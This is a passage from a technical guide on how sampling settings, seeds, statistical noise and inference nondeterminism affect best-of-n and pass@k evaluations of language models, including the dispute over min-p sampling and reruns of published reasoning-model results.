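| Tokens kept, temperature first | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of the top token, temperature first | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Tokens kept, cutoff first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of the top token, cutoff first | 93% | 78% | 65% |

Applying the temperature before the cutoff gives more variety at temperature 2 but less at 0.5, where the second token falls below the threshold and every candidate gets the same token at this step. Two programs that apply identical settings in different orders can therefore differ in opposite directions at high and low temperatures, even though they match exactly at temperature 1.

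A min-p of m applied after the temperature keeps the tokens whose original probability is at least m^T times that of the top token, because dividing the scores by T raises the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. For m = 0.1, m^T is 0.32 at temperature 0.5, 0.01 at temperature 2 and 0.001 at temperature 3.

Sampling can thus be quite cautious even at a very high temperature. With a min-p of 0.7, Mistral 7B scored 40.4 percent on GSM8K at temperature 3, compared with 39.4 percent for greedy decoding. If the software applied the temperature first, the cutoff kept only tokens whose original probability was at least 34 percent of the top token's, so probably only one token remained at most steps.

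Applying temperature before or after top-k makes no difference, because temperature does not change the ranking of the tokens. Combining top-k with a nucleus cutoff introduces another ambiguity, which is whether the software rescales the probabilities after top-k. If it does, the remaining tokens reach the nucleus threshold sooner and fewer of them are kept.

Some newer cutoffs avoid the problem by using tokens' scores instead of their probabilities. *Min-K Sampling* (2026) describes the usual three rules as extremely sensitive to temperature and proposes one based on the gaps between the leading scores. Top-nσ, an earlier score-based rule, keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

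### The same cutoff on two models

The same top-p value can allow very different amounts of variety in two similar models. Suppose an answer has 20 steps at which the model might choose differently. If model A's top token has probability 0.92 at each step, a nucleus cutoff of 0.9 keeps only that token, so all n candidates are identical. If model B's top two tokens have probabilities 0.88 and 0.08, the same cutoff keeps both, and only about 18 percent of its candidates follow the most probable path throughout.

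Without the cutoff, the figures are 19 percent for A and 8 percent for B, so a selector would have plenty of variety to choose from with either model. An experimenter who ran them at top-p 0.9 might wrongly conclude that A can't benefit from best-of-n. The same mistake is possible with two versions of one model if further training has concentrated the later version's probability on fewer tokens.

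The numbers for different cutoffs aren't equivalent either. Whether a top-p of 0.9 or a min-p of 0.1 keeps more tokens depends on the probability distribution. In an example from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, the five most probable tokens have probabilities of 80, 7, 3, 2 and 1 percent. The top-p cutoff keeps the first three, while the min-p cutoff sets the threshold at 8 percent and keeps only the first. With 20 equally likely tokens, the same min-p keeps all 20 and the same top-p keeps 18.

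### Settings that nobody chose

If a request leaves out a cutoff, the inference library may apply a default cutoff of its own. Developers of open models often publish a file of recommended generation settings with the model, and some libraries load it automatically. An evaluation program that runs on top of the library can add its own settings. Any of these can change the temperature as well as the cutoffs, and the defaults can change when someone updates the software or the model's files.

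So two laboratories can run the same model, both truthfully report "temperature 1", and still sample from different distributions. Results in *Turning Up the Heat* show how much this can matter. The GSM8K scores below are percentages for Mistral 7B at temperature 1.

| Nucleus cutoff | Top-k, k = 10 | Top-k, k = 50 | Top-k, k = 177 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1.0) | 20.3 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| 0.95 | 26.3 | 24.9 | 24.6 |
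| 0.9 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 32.8 |
| 0.5 | 38.7 | 37.1 | 40.3 |

Depending on the cutoffs, the score ranges from 17.5 to 40.3 percent. If two laboratories used the same model and temperature but different cutoffs, the one with the looser cutoff would start from a lower single-answer score and might see a larger gain from selection.

The value of k makes little difference here at temperature 1, but it matters much more at higher temperatures. With a nucleus cutoff of 0.5 and a temperature of 2, the model scored 30.4 percent for k = 10, 18.8 for k = 50 and 12.1 for k = 177. A default top-k that has little effect in an ordinary run can therefore distort the results at the high end of a temperature sweep.

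The following checks will catch most unwanted defaults:

1. Set every cutoff explicitly, including the ones that should be off. A top-p of 1 and a min-p of 0 remove nothing. The value that switches off top-k differs between programs.

2. Save the settings that the software used after it combined the request with its defaults, along with the library version and the model's settings file. The command alone may not show them.

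3. Test the result by sampling. Find a prompt for which the model gives some first token a probability of 0.01 before any cutoff, and draw the first token 1,000 times at temperature 1. Without a cutoff, the chance that this token never appears is about 1 in 23,000. If it is missing at temperature 1 but appears at temperature 2, the software is applying the temperature before the cutoff.

Some hosted services do not let users run these checks or change the settings at all.

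### The dispute over min-p

Cutoffs are also hard to compare fairly, as the dispute over min-p shows. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues claimed that min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. ICLR 2025 selected their paper for an oral presentation.

The paper's evidence included a study in which 54 people rated stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. Llama 3 70B generated the stories at three temperatures, with a strict and a loose cutoff at each. The paper reported that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p, and that the difference was statistically significant.

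In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the ratings and found that the original paper had left out the scores for standard sampling without a cutoff, a third of the total. It had also pooled all the settings into one test, including a top-p of 0.1 that did very badly and pulled down the top-p average. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared min-p with each of the other two methods at the loose cutoff, separately for each temperature and rating. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 tests at the 5 percent level, but in only 1 of 12 after correcting for the number of tests.

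This undermines the claim that min-p is consistently better, but it does not show that the methods are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, though often by very little, and a test can miss a small real difference. A more basic weakness is that everyone read the same three stories for each setting, so the scores partly reflect which stories the model happened to write, and no statistical test across raters can correct for that. Standard sampling at temperature 1 appeared twice, with different stories, and averaged 7.55 for quality the first time and 7.96 the second. That gap is larger than min-p's lead over top-p at the same temperature with the loose cutoffs (8.02 against 7.67).

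In response, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues added the missing scores and ran a second study. They explained that the first had used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which they said applies temperature after the cutoff, and they switched to vLLM, which they said applies it before. (Anyone relying on either order should check it in the version they are running.) They also changed the cutoffs, recruited different raters and asked for longer stories. The average quality ratings in the second study were:

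| Temperature | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Top-p 0.95 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 7.57 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 7.37 | 7.50 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 5.80 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues took this as confirmation that min-p keeps text coherent at temperatures where other methods fail. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p has a large advantage only at settings where it scores below its own best, so it offers little to someone who wants the best stories. They also believe that one diversity score for min-p at temperature 2 should be 5.80, not the printed 7.80, which would be the highest in the study.

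The order of operations cannot explain why the quality rating for standard sampling at temperature 3 fell from about 6.8 to 1.0 between the two studies, because standard sampling has no cutoff. The new raters and instructions may account for some of the drop. But a rating of 6.8 is hard to believe for unrestricted text at that temperature, because the closely related Llama 3.1 70B solved only 0.08 percent of GSM8K problems at temperature 3 without a cutoff. A default top-k left on in the first study would explain the high rating, but this is only a guess.

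Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the methods on GSM8K, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of nine models. They tried 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six values for each cutoff. For each method, they picked N settings at random, kept the best score, and averaged over 150 repetitions, with N from 1 to 100. They call this a "best-of-N" analysis, but it selects among settings, not answers. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that with equal N, the method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, while top-p did better for the other three. After the original team pointed out a problem with the prompt format, a second run produced higher scores for min-p on two Gemma models.

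This is good evidence that min-p has no general advantage in single-answer accuracy on GSM8K. It is weaker evidence about best-of-n, because pass@k at large k may peak at a higher temperature, where cutoffs matter more than they do at the low temperatures that usually give the best single-answer scores.

The two sides still disagree. The original team withdrew its figures for how many projects use min-p, but still concludes in a later version of its paper that min-p consistently outperforms existing methods. The team also cites independent results, including a creative-writing score of 62 for min-p at temperature 1.5 against 51.5 for a baseline at temperature 1.0. Both the temperature and the cutoff differ in that comparison, so readers can't tell which one helped. Schaeffer (2026) writes that the paper's central claims were never updated, and that the conference's programme chairs advised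 his group to post a public comment. In its own paper, his group allows that min-p may sometimes help at higher temperatures, and says that more research is needed to establish whether all the methods perform alike after equal tuning.

### Why the method with more settings tends to win

The original paper also used a language model to judge creative writing. Each method's score was the percentage of comparisons it won against standard sampling at temperature 1. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as standard sampling.

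Such a difference can create an apparent winner from noise alone. The 95 percent margins on these win rates were about 3.7 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.9. If all of a method's settings have the same true win rate, the best observed one will on average exceed it by 1.9 × e(m), where m is the number of settings and e(m) is again the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose every setting of every method truly wins 50 percent of the time:

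| Number of settings tried | Expected best win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.1% |
| 10 | 52.9% |
| 20 | 53.5% |

A method with 20 settings would then appear to beat one with two by 2.4 points. It would beat one with 10 settings by only 0.6 points, so noise from unequal tuning is a better explanation for a lead over standard sampling than for a lead over top-p. (The formula assumes independent errors. These win rates share a set of baseline answers, so their errors are partly linked and the true inflation is probably smaller.)

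Luck affected the published scores in the same way. Min-p's best win rate was 56.5 percent, with a cutoff of 0.1 at temperature 1.5, but the same settings with another seed gave 52.9 percent. Min-p may still have a real advantage here, but the highest score overstates it.

Luck aside, testing more settings also helps a method because they are more likely to include a good one. In the second human study, top-p at temperature 2 scored 1.37 for quality with a cutoff of 0.95 and 7.37 with a cutoff of 0.9. Testing only 0.95 would have made min-p look far better than top-p, when their best tested settings scored almost the same. Giving each method the same number of settings is therefore not enough if one method's settings all lie in a bad range. A fair comparison requires searching each method's useful range with equal effort, choosing the best settings on tuning tasks, and rerunning them on new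 tasks with new seeds.

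## Seeds, repeated runs and the noise in a best-of-n score

A new seed can change a score even when every setting stays the same, as it did for min-p's best win rate. An experimenter needs to know how much best-of-n scores vary by chance before attributing a difference between two of them to temperature, a cutoff or a better model.

### What a seed fixes

Using the same seed is not enough to make an answer repeat. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list what else has to stay the same: the model's weights, the full text it receives, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment. The user doesn't always control the numerical environment, particularly on a hosted service. If the model also uses tools, a web page or database it reads can change between runs even when the seed is the same.

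Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable but no more accurate. If a run scores well by luck, running it again with the same seed produces the same high score.

### Sixteen requests, four candidates

The first mistake to look for is reusing seeds across candidates. Suppose a script sends 16 requests in four batches and restarts its seeds at 0 for each batch. If the service applies the seeds, the 16 requests produce only four different candidates, each repeated four times. At a success rate of 0.1 per draw, the chance of at least one success is then 34 percent, compared with 81 percent for 16 independent draws.

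Duplicates leave the average single-answer score unchanged, so that score does not reveal them. They do bias the pass@k estimator. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) names independent draws as one of its two critical assumptions, the other being a pool that is large relative to k. In this example the true pass@4 is 34 percent, but the estimator applied to the pool of 16 gives 26 percent on average, because many of its groups of four contain the same answer more than once. A majority vote among the 16 likewise counts only four independent answers.

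Researchers can detect reused seeds by saving the seed with every answer and counting the distinct seeds for each question. Counting identical texts also helps. At temperature 1, long answers should almost never match word for word, so a pool in which every text appears exactly four times is a clear sign of reuse. At low temperatures, answers drawn with different seeds often match too, so only the seeds can show whether any were reused.

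A simple remedy is to compute the seed from both the question number and the candidate number, for example 1,000 × question + candidate for up to 1,000 candidates. Without the question number, every question would use the same random numbers. If every answer were a single token and the correct one always came first in the vocabulary, one lucky number could then make the model right on the whole test.

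### The questions and the draws

Even with correct seeds, a score is uncertain for two reasons. Another equally good set of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have drawn different answers to the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. For N questions and m draws on each, the variance of the average single-answer score is

(V + W/m) / N

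where V is the variance of the true success rates between questions and W is the average variance of one draw on a given question. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

AIME, the high-school mathematics competition, has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. With one draw per question and an accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and a 95 percent interval extends about 18 points either way.

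More draws reduce only part of this. In one of Miller's examples, the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. On 30 such questions, the standard errors in points are:

| Draws per question | From the draws | From the questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

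Treating ten draws on each of 30 questions as 300 independent results would give a standard error of 2.9 points, half the true figure.

The relevant column depends on the claim. The noise from the draws is enough for a claim that a model does better on these 30 questions, but a claim that it is better at competition mathematics also has to include the noise from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises papers that report the spread between repeated runs as their whole uncertainty, since every run uses the same questions.

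Lowering the temperature moves noise from the draws to the choice of questions. Suppose the success rates in Miller's example belong to true-or-false questions at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model would always answer half of them correctly and always get the other half wrong. Repeated runs would agree perfectly, but V would triple to 1/4. With 30 questions, the standard error would stay at 9.1 points however many draws the experimenter made, whereas more draws at temperature 1 could reduce it to 5.3. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the draws at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was similar. Close agreement between runs at a low temperature therefore doesn't show that a score is precise.

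Temperature 0 does not guarantee that repeated runs agree, either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from three models in two agent programs. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

### Why exactly k draws are too few

Pass@k is noisier than it needs to be when the experimenter draws only k candidates per question. Each question is then scored only on whether any candidate is correct, so one correct candidate counts the same as nine. Drawing more than k candidates lets the estimator use the number of correct answers.

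Suppose a model has a 1 in 15 chance of solving a question on each draw, so its pass@10 is almost exactly 50 percent. The table shows the standard deviation of the pass@10 estimate, in percentage points, for one such question and for the average over 30 such questions.

| Pool size | One question | Average of 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 32 | 5.9 |
| 40 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 2.5 |

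Splitting the pool of 40 into four separate groups of ten and averaging their results would give 25 points for one question. The estimator gets 22 from the same draws because it averages over every possible group. For a pool of m draws that is several times larger than k, the standard deviation for one question is roughly

k(1 − p)^(k−1) × √(p(1 − p)/m)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the exact distribution for smaller pools. The pool still needs at least k samples, because *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists below that size.

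*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that a pool of two to four times k is stable enough. That is reasonable for a test of several hundred questions. On 30 questions that are all as uncertain as this one, a pool of that size would give a 95 percent margin of error of 8 to 12 points from the draws alone. Real tests have a smaller margin because they usually include questions that the model always or never solves, which add no noise of this kind.

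### Hochlehnert and colleagues' reruns

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) measured how much this noise had affected published results. The original papers on the models it examined had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and averaged results over 1 to 64 runs.

They first ran nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024, the 40 questions of AMC 2023 (an easier competition) and 500 MATH problems. Six had 1.5 billion parameters. These were a small DeepSeek-R1 model and five versions of it that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The other three had 7 billion parameters. All nine ran at temperature 0.8 with a nucleus cutoff of 0.9.

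Scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds on AIME and up to 13 on AMC. The 15 points are probably the range between runs, although the paper describes the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. A score on 30 independent questions can't have a standard deviation much above 9, and the largest in the paper's AIME 2024 results is 8.9. For the small DeepSeek model the standard deviation was 4.8 points, so two single runs of it would differ by 10 points or more about one time in seven.

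Hochlehnert and colleagues then changed one factor at a time:

| Factor | Values tested | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1, nucleus cutoff 0.9 | 15 points |
| Nucleus cutoff (top-p) | 0 to 1, temperature 0.8 | 8 points |
| Hardware | five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | two programs | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but more variation between runs. Higher top-p generally improved accuracy without adding variation. Cutting answers short or leaving out the model's usual prompt format lowered scores.

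Chance accounts for part of these differences. A ten-run average for the small DeepSeek model has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the best and worst of eleven such averages would differ by about 5 points even if the setting had no effect. With five clusters, they would differ by 3 or 4 points. The software comparison used only three seeds. One model scored 26.6 percent with both programs, while the second model scored 22.2 percent with one program and 17.7 percent with the other, a gap that can arise by chance in three runs. The temperature effect is too large for chance to explain, but the other three effects are less certain.

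Next, they retested published models on six mathematics tests using the same procedure. They ran ten seeds for the small tests and three for the rest, and tuned temperature and cutoff for each model. The table gives the average score in percent and the standard deviation between runs for the small DeepSeek model and seven versions trained from it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
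| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of all the versions, they judged only DeepScaleR's gains robust. Its leads of 8.3 and 8.0 points are both more than three standard errors, where the standard errors include noise from the draws.

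Gains from other kinds of training held up better. Reinforcement learning improved models that had not already learned from worked reasoning, but on most tests it improved them less than ordinary instruction tuning did. Training on worked solutions gave the most dependable gains. OpenThinker, a model trained this way, scored 30.5 percent on AIME 2024 and 26.0 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 percent for the model it was trained from.

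Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on AIME 2025 to overfitting, meaning that developers had tuned their methods to the older test. The evidence for this is weak in some cases. For example, FastCuRL's lead shrank from 7.6 to 4.7 points, but that 2.9-point drop is only about one standard error.

Hochlehnert and colleagues' pass@k results matter most for best-of-n. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led the model it was trained from by 9.0 points with one draw, 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. On AMC 2023, it led by 6.1 points with one draw but trailed by 1.7 with ten. For s1.1-7B, which was trained on worked solutions, the lead on AIME 2024 grew from 5.7 points with one draw to 13.5 with ten. They conclude that the training causes no consistent loss of diversity, and say that pass@k fell only when pass@1 also fell. DeepScaleR's AMC result contradicts the claim about pass@k, but 1.7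 points is less than one question out of 40, so the drop could be noise. Still, a robust gain with one draw can nearly disappear with ten, so each value of k needs its own comparison.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually find the same questions hard. An experimenter who gives both the same test and analyses the difference on each question removes much of the noise from the choice of questions. Wang estimates how large a gap between two models has to be to reach significance at the 5 percent level on HumanEval, the 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues introduced:

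| Analysis | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one draw per question | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many draws averaged | 8 points |
| Differences per question, one draw | 8 points |
| Differences per question, many draws averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and extra draws work best together because each reduces noise from a different source. Across many tests, Wang found that at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, random variation between draws usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

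The experimenter can also give both models the same random numbers, so that neither gets luckier draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) do this in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. At each step, the sampler draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling. Two models pick the same token if their probabilities are identical, and usually do if their probabilities are close.

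Coupling affects only which answers the experimenter compares, and leaves each model's distribution of answers unchanged. In practice, the two models need the same vocabulary, the same kind of sampler and the same seed for a given question and candidate. In best-of-n, each candidate for a question also needs a different seed.

Suppose model A is right on 10 percent of draws and model B on 12 percent, and that with shared random numbers B is right whenever A is. With ten draws, A solves a question 65 percent of the time and B 72 percent. If they draw independently, exactly one of them solves it 43 percent of the time, mostly through luck. If they share random numbers, this happens 7 percent of the time, and the one that solves it is always B. Sharing random numbers reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by a factor of about 6.6.

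Real savings are smaller because answers diverge. In a comparison of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice computer science questions, coupling needed 40 percent fewer samples for the same error. The saving reached 75 percent for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. Coupling is most useful for comparing a model with a compressed or slightly retrained version of itself. It reduces only the noise from the draws, so it can't make up for having few questions.

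For average scores, coupled and independent sampling give the same result in the long run, but for win rates they may not. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct a case with three models and two prompts, each of which has one preferred response. The models give the preferred response with these probabilities:

| Model | First prompt | Second prompt | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
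| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 3 ranks first with independent sampling, while model 1 ranks first with coupled sampling. Coupling produces more ties, and a tie earns no credit in these win rates. Counting a tie as half a win makes the two methods agree in this example, with model 1 first in both.

The same thing happened in an experiment with six Llama models, 500 user questions and GPT-4o as judge. With independent sampling, an 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit compressed version shared first place, but with coupling the original alone ranked first. Researchers who report coupled win rates therefore have to state how they count ties.

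### How many questions, draws and runs

Miller's formula for planning a comparison also works for best-of-n scores. To detect a true difference of δ between two models 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of questions has to be at least

N = 7.85 × (ω² + v) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions in the true difference between the models, and v is the variance that the draws add to the measured difference on one question. Larger pools reduce v but not ω².

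Suppose ω² is 0.04 and the planned score is pass@10. Both models solve 40 percent of the questions about once in 15 draws, and always or never solve the rest. To detect a difference of 5 points, the experiment needs:

| Pool per question | Questions needed | Draws per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 754 | 7,540 |
| 20 | 389 | 7,780 |
| 40 | 248 | 9,920 |
| 100 | 173 | 17,300 |

If suitable questions are plentiful, using many questions with a small pool takes the least computation. If they are scarce, larger pools can make up for having fewer questions, but at least 126 questions are still needed here. With only 30 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 25 points for a pool of 10 and 12 points for a pool of 100, and it stays at 10 points or more however many draws are made.

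(Miller's own example gives 969 questions for a 3-point difference and advises at least 1,000. It uses ω² = 1/9, but the correlation of 0.5 that it assumes gives 1/12, which needs 727.)

The steps are as follows:

1. State the claim, including k, the selector, the smallest difference that matters and whether the claim extends beyond the questions in the test. If it doesn't, leave out ω².

2. Run a pilot on about 50 questions like those in the final test, with a pool of at least 4k draws per question for each model and a different seed for each draw.

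3. Split each question's pool into two halves and compute the difference between the models in each half. The covariance of the two differences across questions estimates ω². Half of their average squared gap estimates v for a pool of half the size, and doubling a pool cuts v roughly in half. This works for any selector. The simpler method of taking the variance of the measured differences as ω² includes noise from the draws. In Wang's test with five draws per question, estimates without a correction for this were wrong by about 70 percent.

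4. Calculate N for several pool sizes and choose the cheapest combination. If the test has a fixed number of questions, turn the formula round to find the smallest detectable difference. If that is larger than the difference in the claim, the experiment can't settle it.

5. Give both models the same questions, and compute the best-of-n difference on each one. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √N. It already includes both sources of noise.

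6. Adjust for related questions. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 problems in ten languages each, and in Miller's data the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one that treats all 2,500 as independent. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that makes this adjustment.

7. Take more care with small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars tend to be much too narrow below a few hundred questions, and provide Bayesian alternatives. When each question gives a yes or a no, a sign test is simpler. If A solves six questions that B misses and B solves one that A misses, A leads by 16.7 points on a 30-question test. But a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven in seven tosses 12.5 percent of the time.

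8. Repeat the whole comparison at least once on another day or machine. Extra runs on the same system do the same job as a larger pool, but a rerun elsewhere can reveal variation that seeds don't control. If the claim is about a training method, repeat the training too, since one trained model may be a lucky one.

A reader who has only the published scores can use Wang's rule of thumb. When two models answer the same N questions once each, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy of either model. At 50 percent accuracy, a difference has to reach about 18 points on 30 questions, or 4.4 points on 500, to be significant. The rule is also a sensible first check for pass@k scores computed from exactly k draws, because each question is still scored as pass or fail. Wang tested it mainly on single answers, however.

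## Inference services that give varying outputs or refuse sampling settings

Many inference services can return different text when a request is repeated at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding uses no random numbers, because the token scores vary slightly between requests. Some services also reject a temperature setting or silently ignore it, so an experimenter who tries to vary temperature may not be varying anything.

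### How a rounding error changes an answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

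A language model computes its token scores from sums that can have thousands of terms. Servers process several requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. In a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums on its own. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts. This changes the order of addition, which changes the scores very slightly. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service.

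Most of these differences have no effect on a greedy answer. But if two tokens are nearly tied for the highest probability, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the text then differs from that token on. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a gap of 0.125 between the two tokens' scores (logits). BF16, the 16-bit number format used in this test, stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so if the scores were in that range, a single rounding step could account for the change.

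In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab measured how much a model's output can vary at temperature 0. He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 put Feynman's birth in Queens, New York, and eight put it in New York City. With batch-invariant calculations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

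Thinking Machines Lab argues that the calculations behind a token almost never add numbers in an order that depends on which core finishes first. It notes that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. Many people nevertheless blame the hardware's parallelism for varying outputs, and Yuan and colleagues describe the order of addition as depending on the scheduling of parallel threads. If Thinking Machines Lab is right, a server that received an identical set of requests would return identical answers. Someone who tests a private machine with nothing else running on it may therefore get the same answers every time, then see them vary when the machine takes on other work.

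### The cost of identical outputs

Batch-invariant calculation is slower because the software can't always split each sum in the fastest way. For example, if the model has to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens and four cores are free, ordinary software might give each core 250 tokens. A batch-invariant version uses a fixed piece size, such as 256 tokens, however many cores are free, so it would split the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and a remainder of 232. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

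SGLang, a widely used inference program, added a deterministic mode based on this work. According to *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, this mode was on average 34 percent slower than normal with two of the three attention programs tested, and 45 to 55 percent slower with the third. LMSYS compares its 34 percent with the 61.5 percent slowdown implied by 42 seconds versus 26, but the comparison is loose because the two tests used different workloads. In sets of 50 trials, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

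The deterministic mode also accepts a separate seed for each request above temperature 0, and the same prompt and seed then always give the same sample. In a best-of-n experiment, an experimenter can give every candidate its own seed and later regenerate any of them exactly. At its release, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and it was deterministic only when a model ran on one or two GPUs.

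Another remedy is to compute with more digits, so that rounding errors are rarely large enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the runs in BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format with smaller rounding errors than BF16) and FP32 (a 32-bit format). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024 across the twelve setups, in percentage points.

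| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The first two models reason at length before answering, so a near-tie has many more chances to occur. In BF16, over 90 percent of the first model's answers to 500 MATH problems diverged at some point between setups, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

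FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 percent. Higher precision does not guarantee identical outputs, but it helps when the hardware changes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that even with batch invariance, a different GPU or software version may give different results.

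No batch size is known to avoid the problem. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in token probabilities with smaller batches, with four GPUs rather than two, and slightly more on A100 GPUs than on L40S ones. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found more variation with larger batches. The two results need not conflict, because Yuan's group held the batch size fixed and changed the number of GPUs, whereas Fu's group used one GPU and ran each question alongside other prompts.

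### Accidental candidates at temperature 0

Fu and colleagues examined token probabilities instead of the finished text. They ran each question 50 times in BF16 on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Most token probabilities hardly changed between runs, and the variation was concentrated in tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8.

The softmax function explains the pattern. Rounding disturbs the scores by similar amounts everywhere, but a small change d in one token's score changes its probability by about

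p(1 − p) × d

If d is 0.1, a token probability of 50 percent changes by 2.5 percentage points, one of 20 percent by 1.6 points and one of 99 percent by only 0.1 points.

Fu and colleagues conclude from this that the variation probably has a non-negligible effect on text sampled at temperatures above 0. It can change which text a given seed produces, but it is much less likely to change a score averaged over many draws, because an error that raises a token's probability in one request may lower it in the next.

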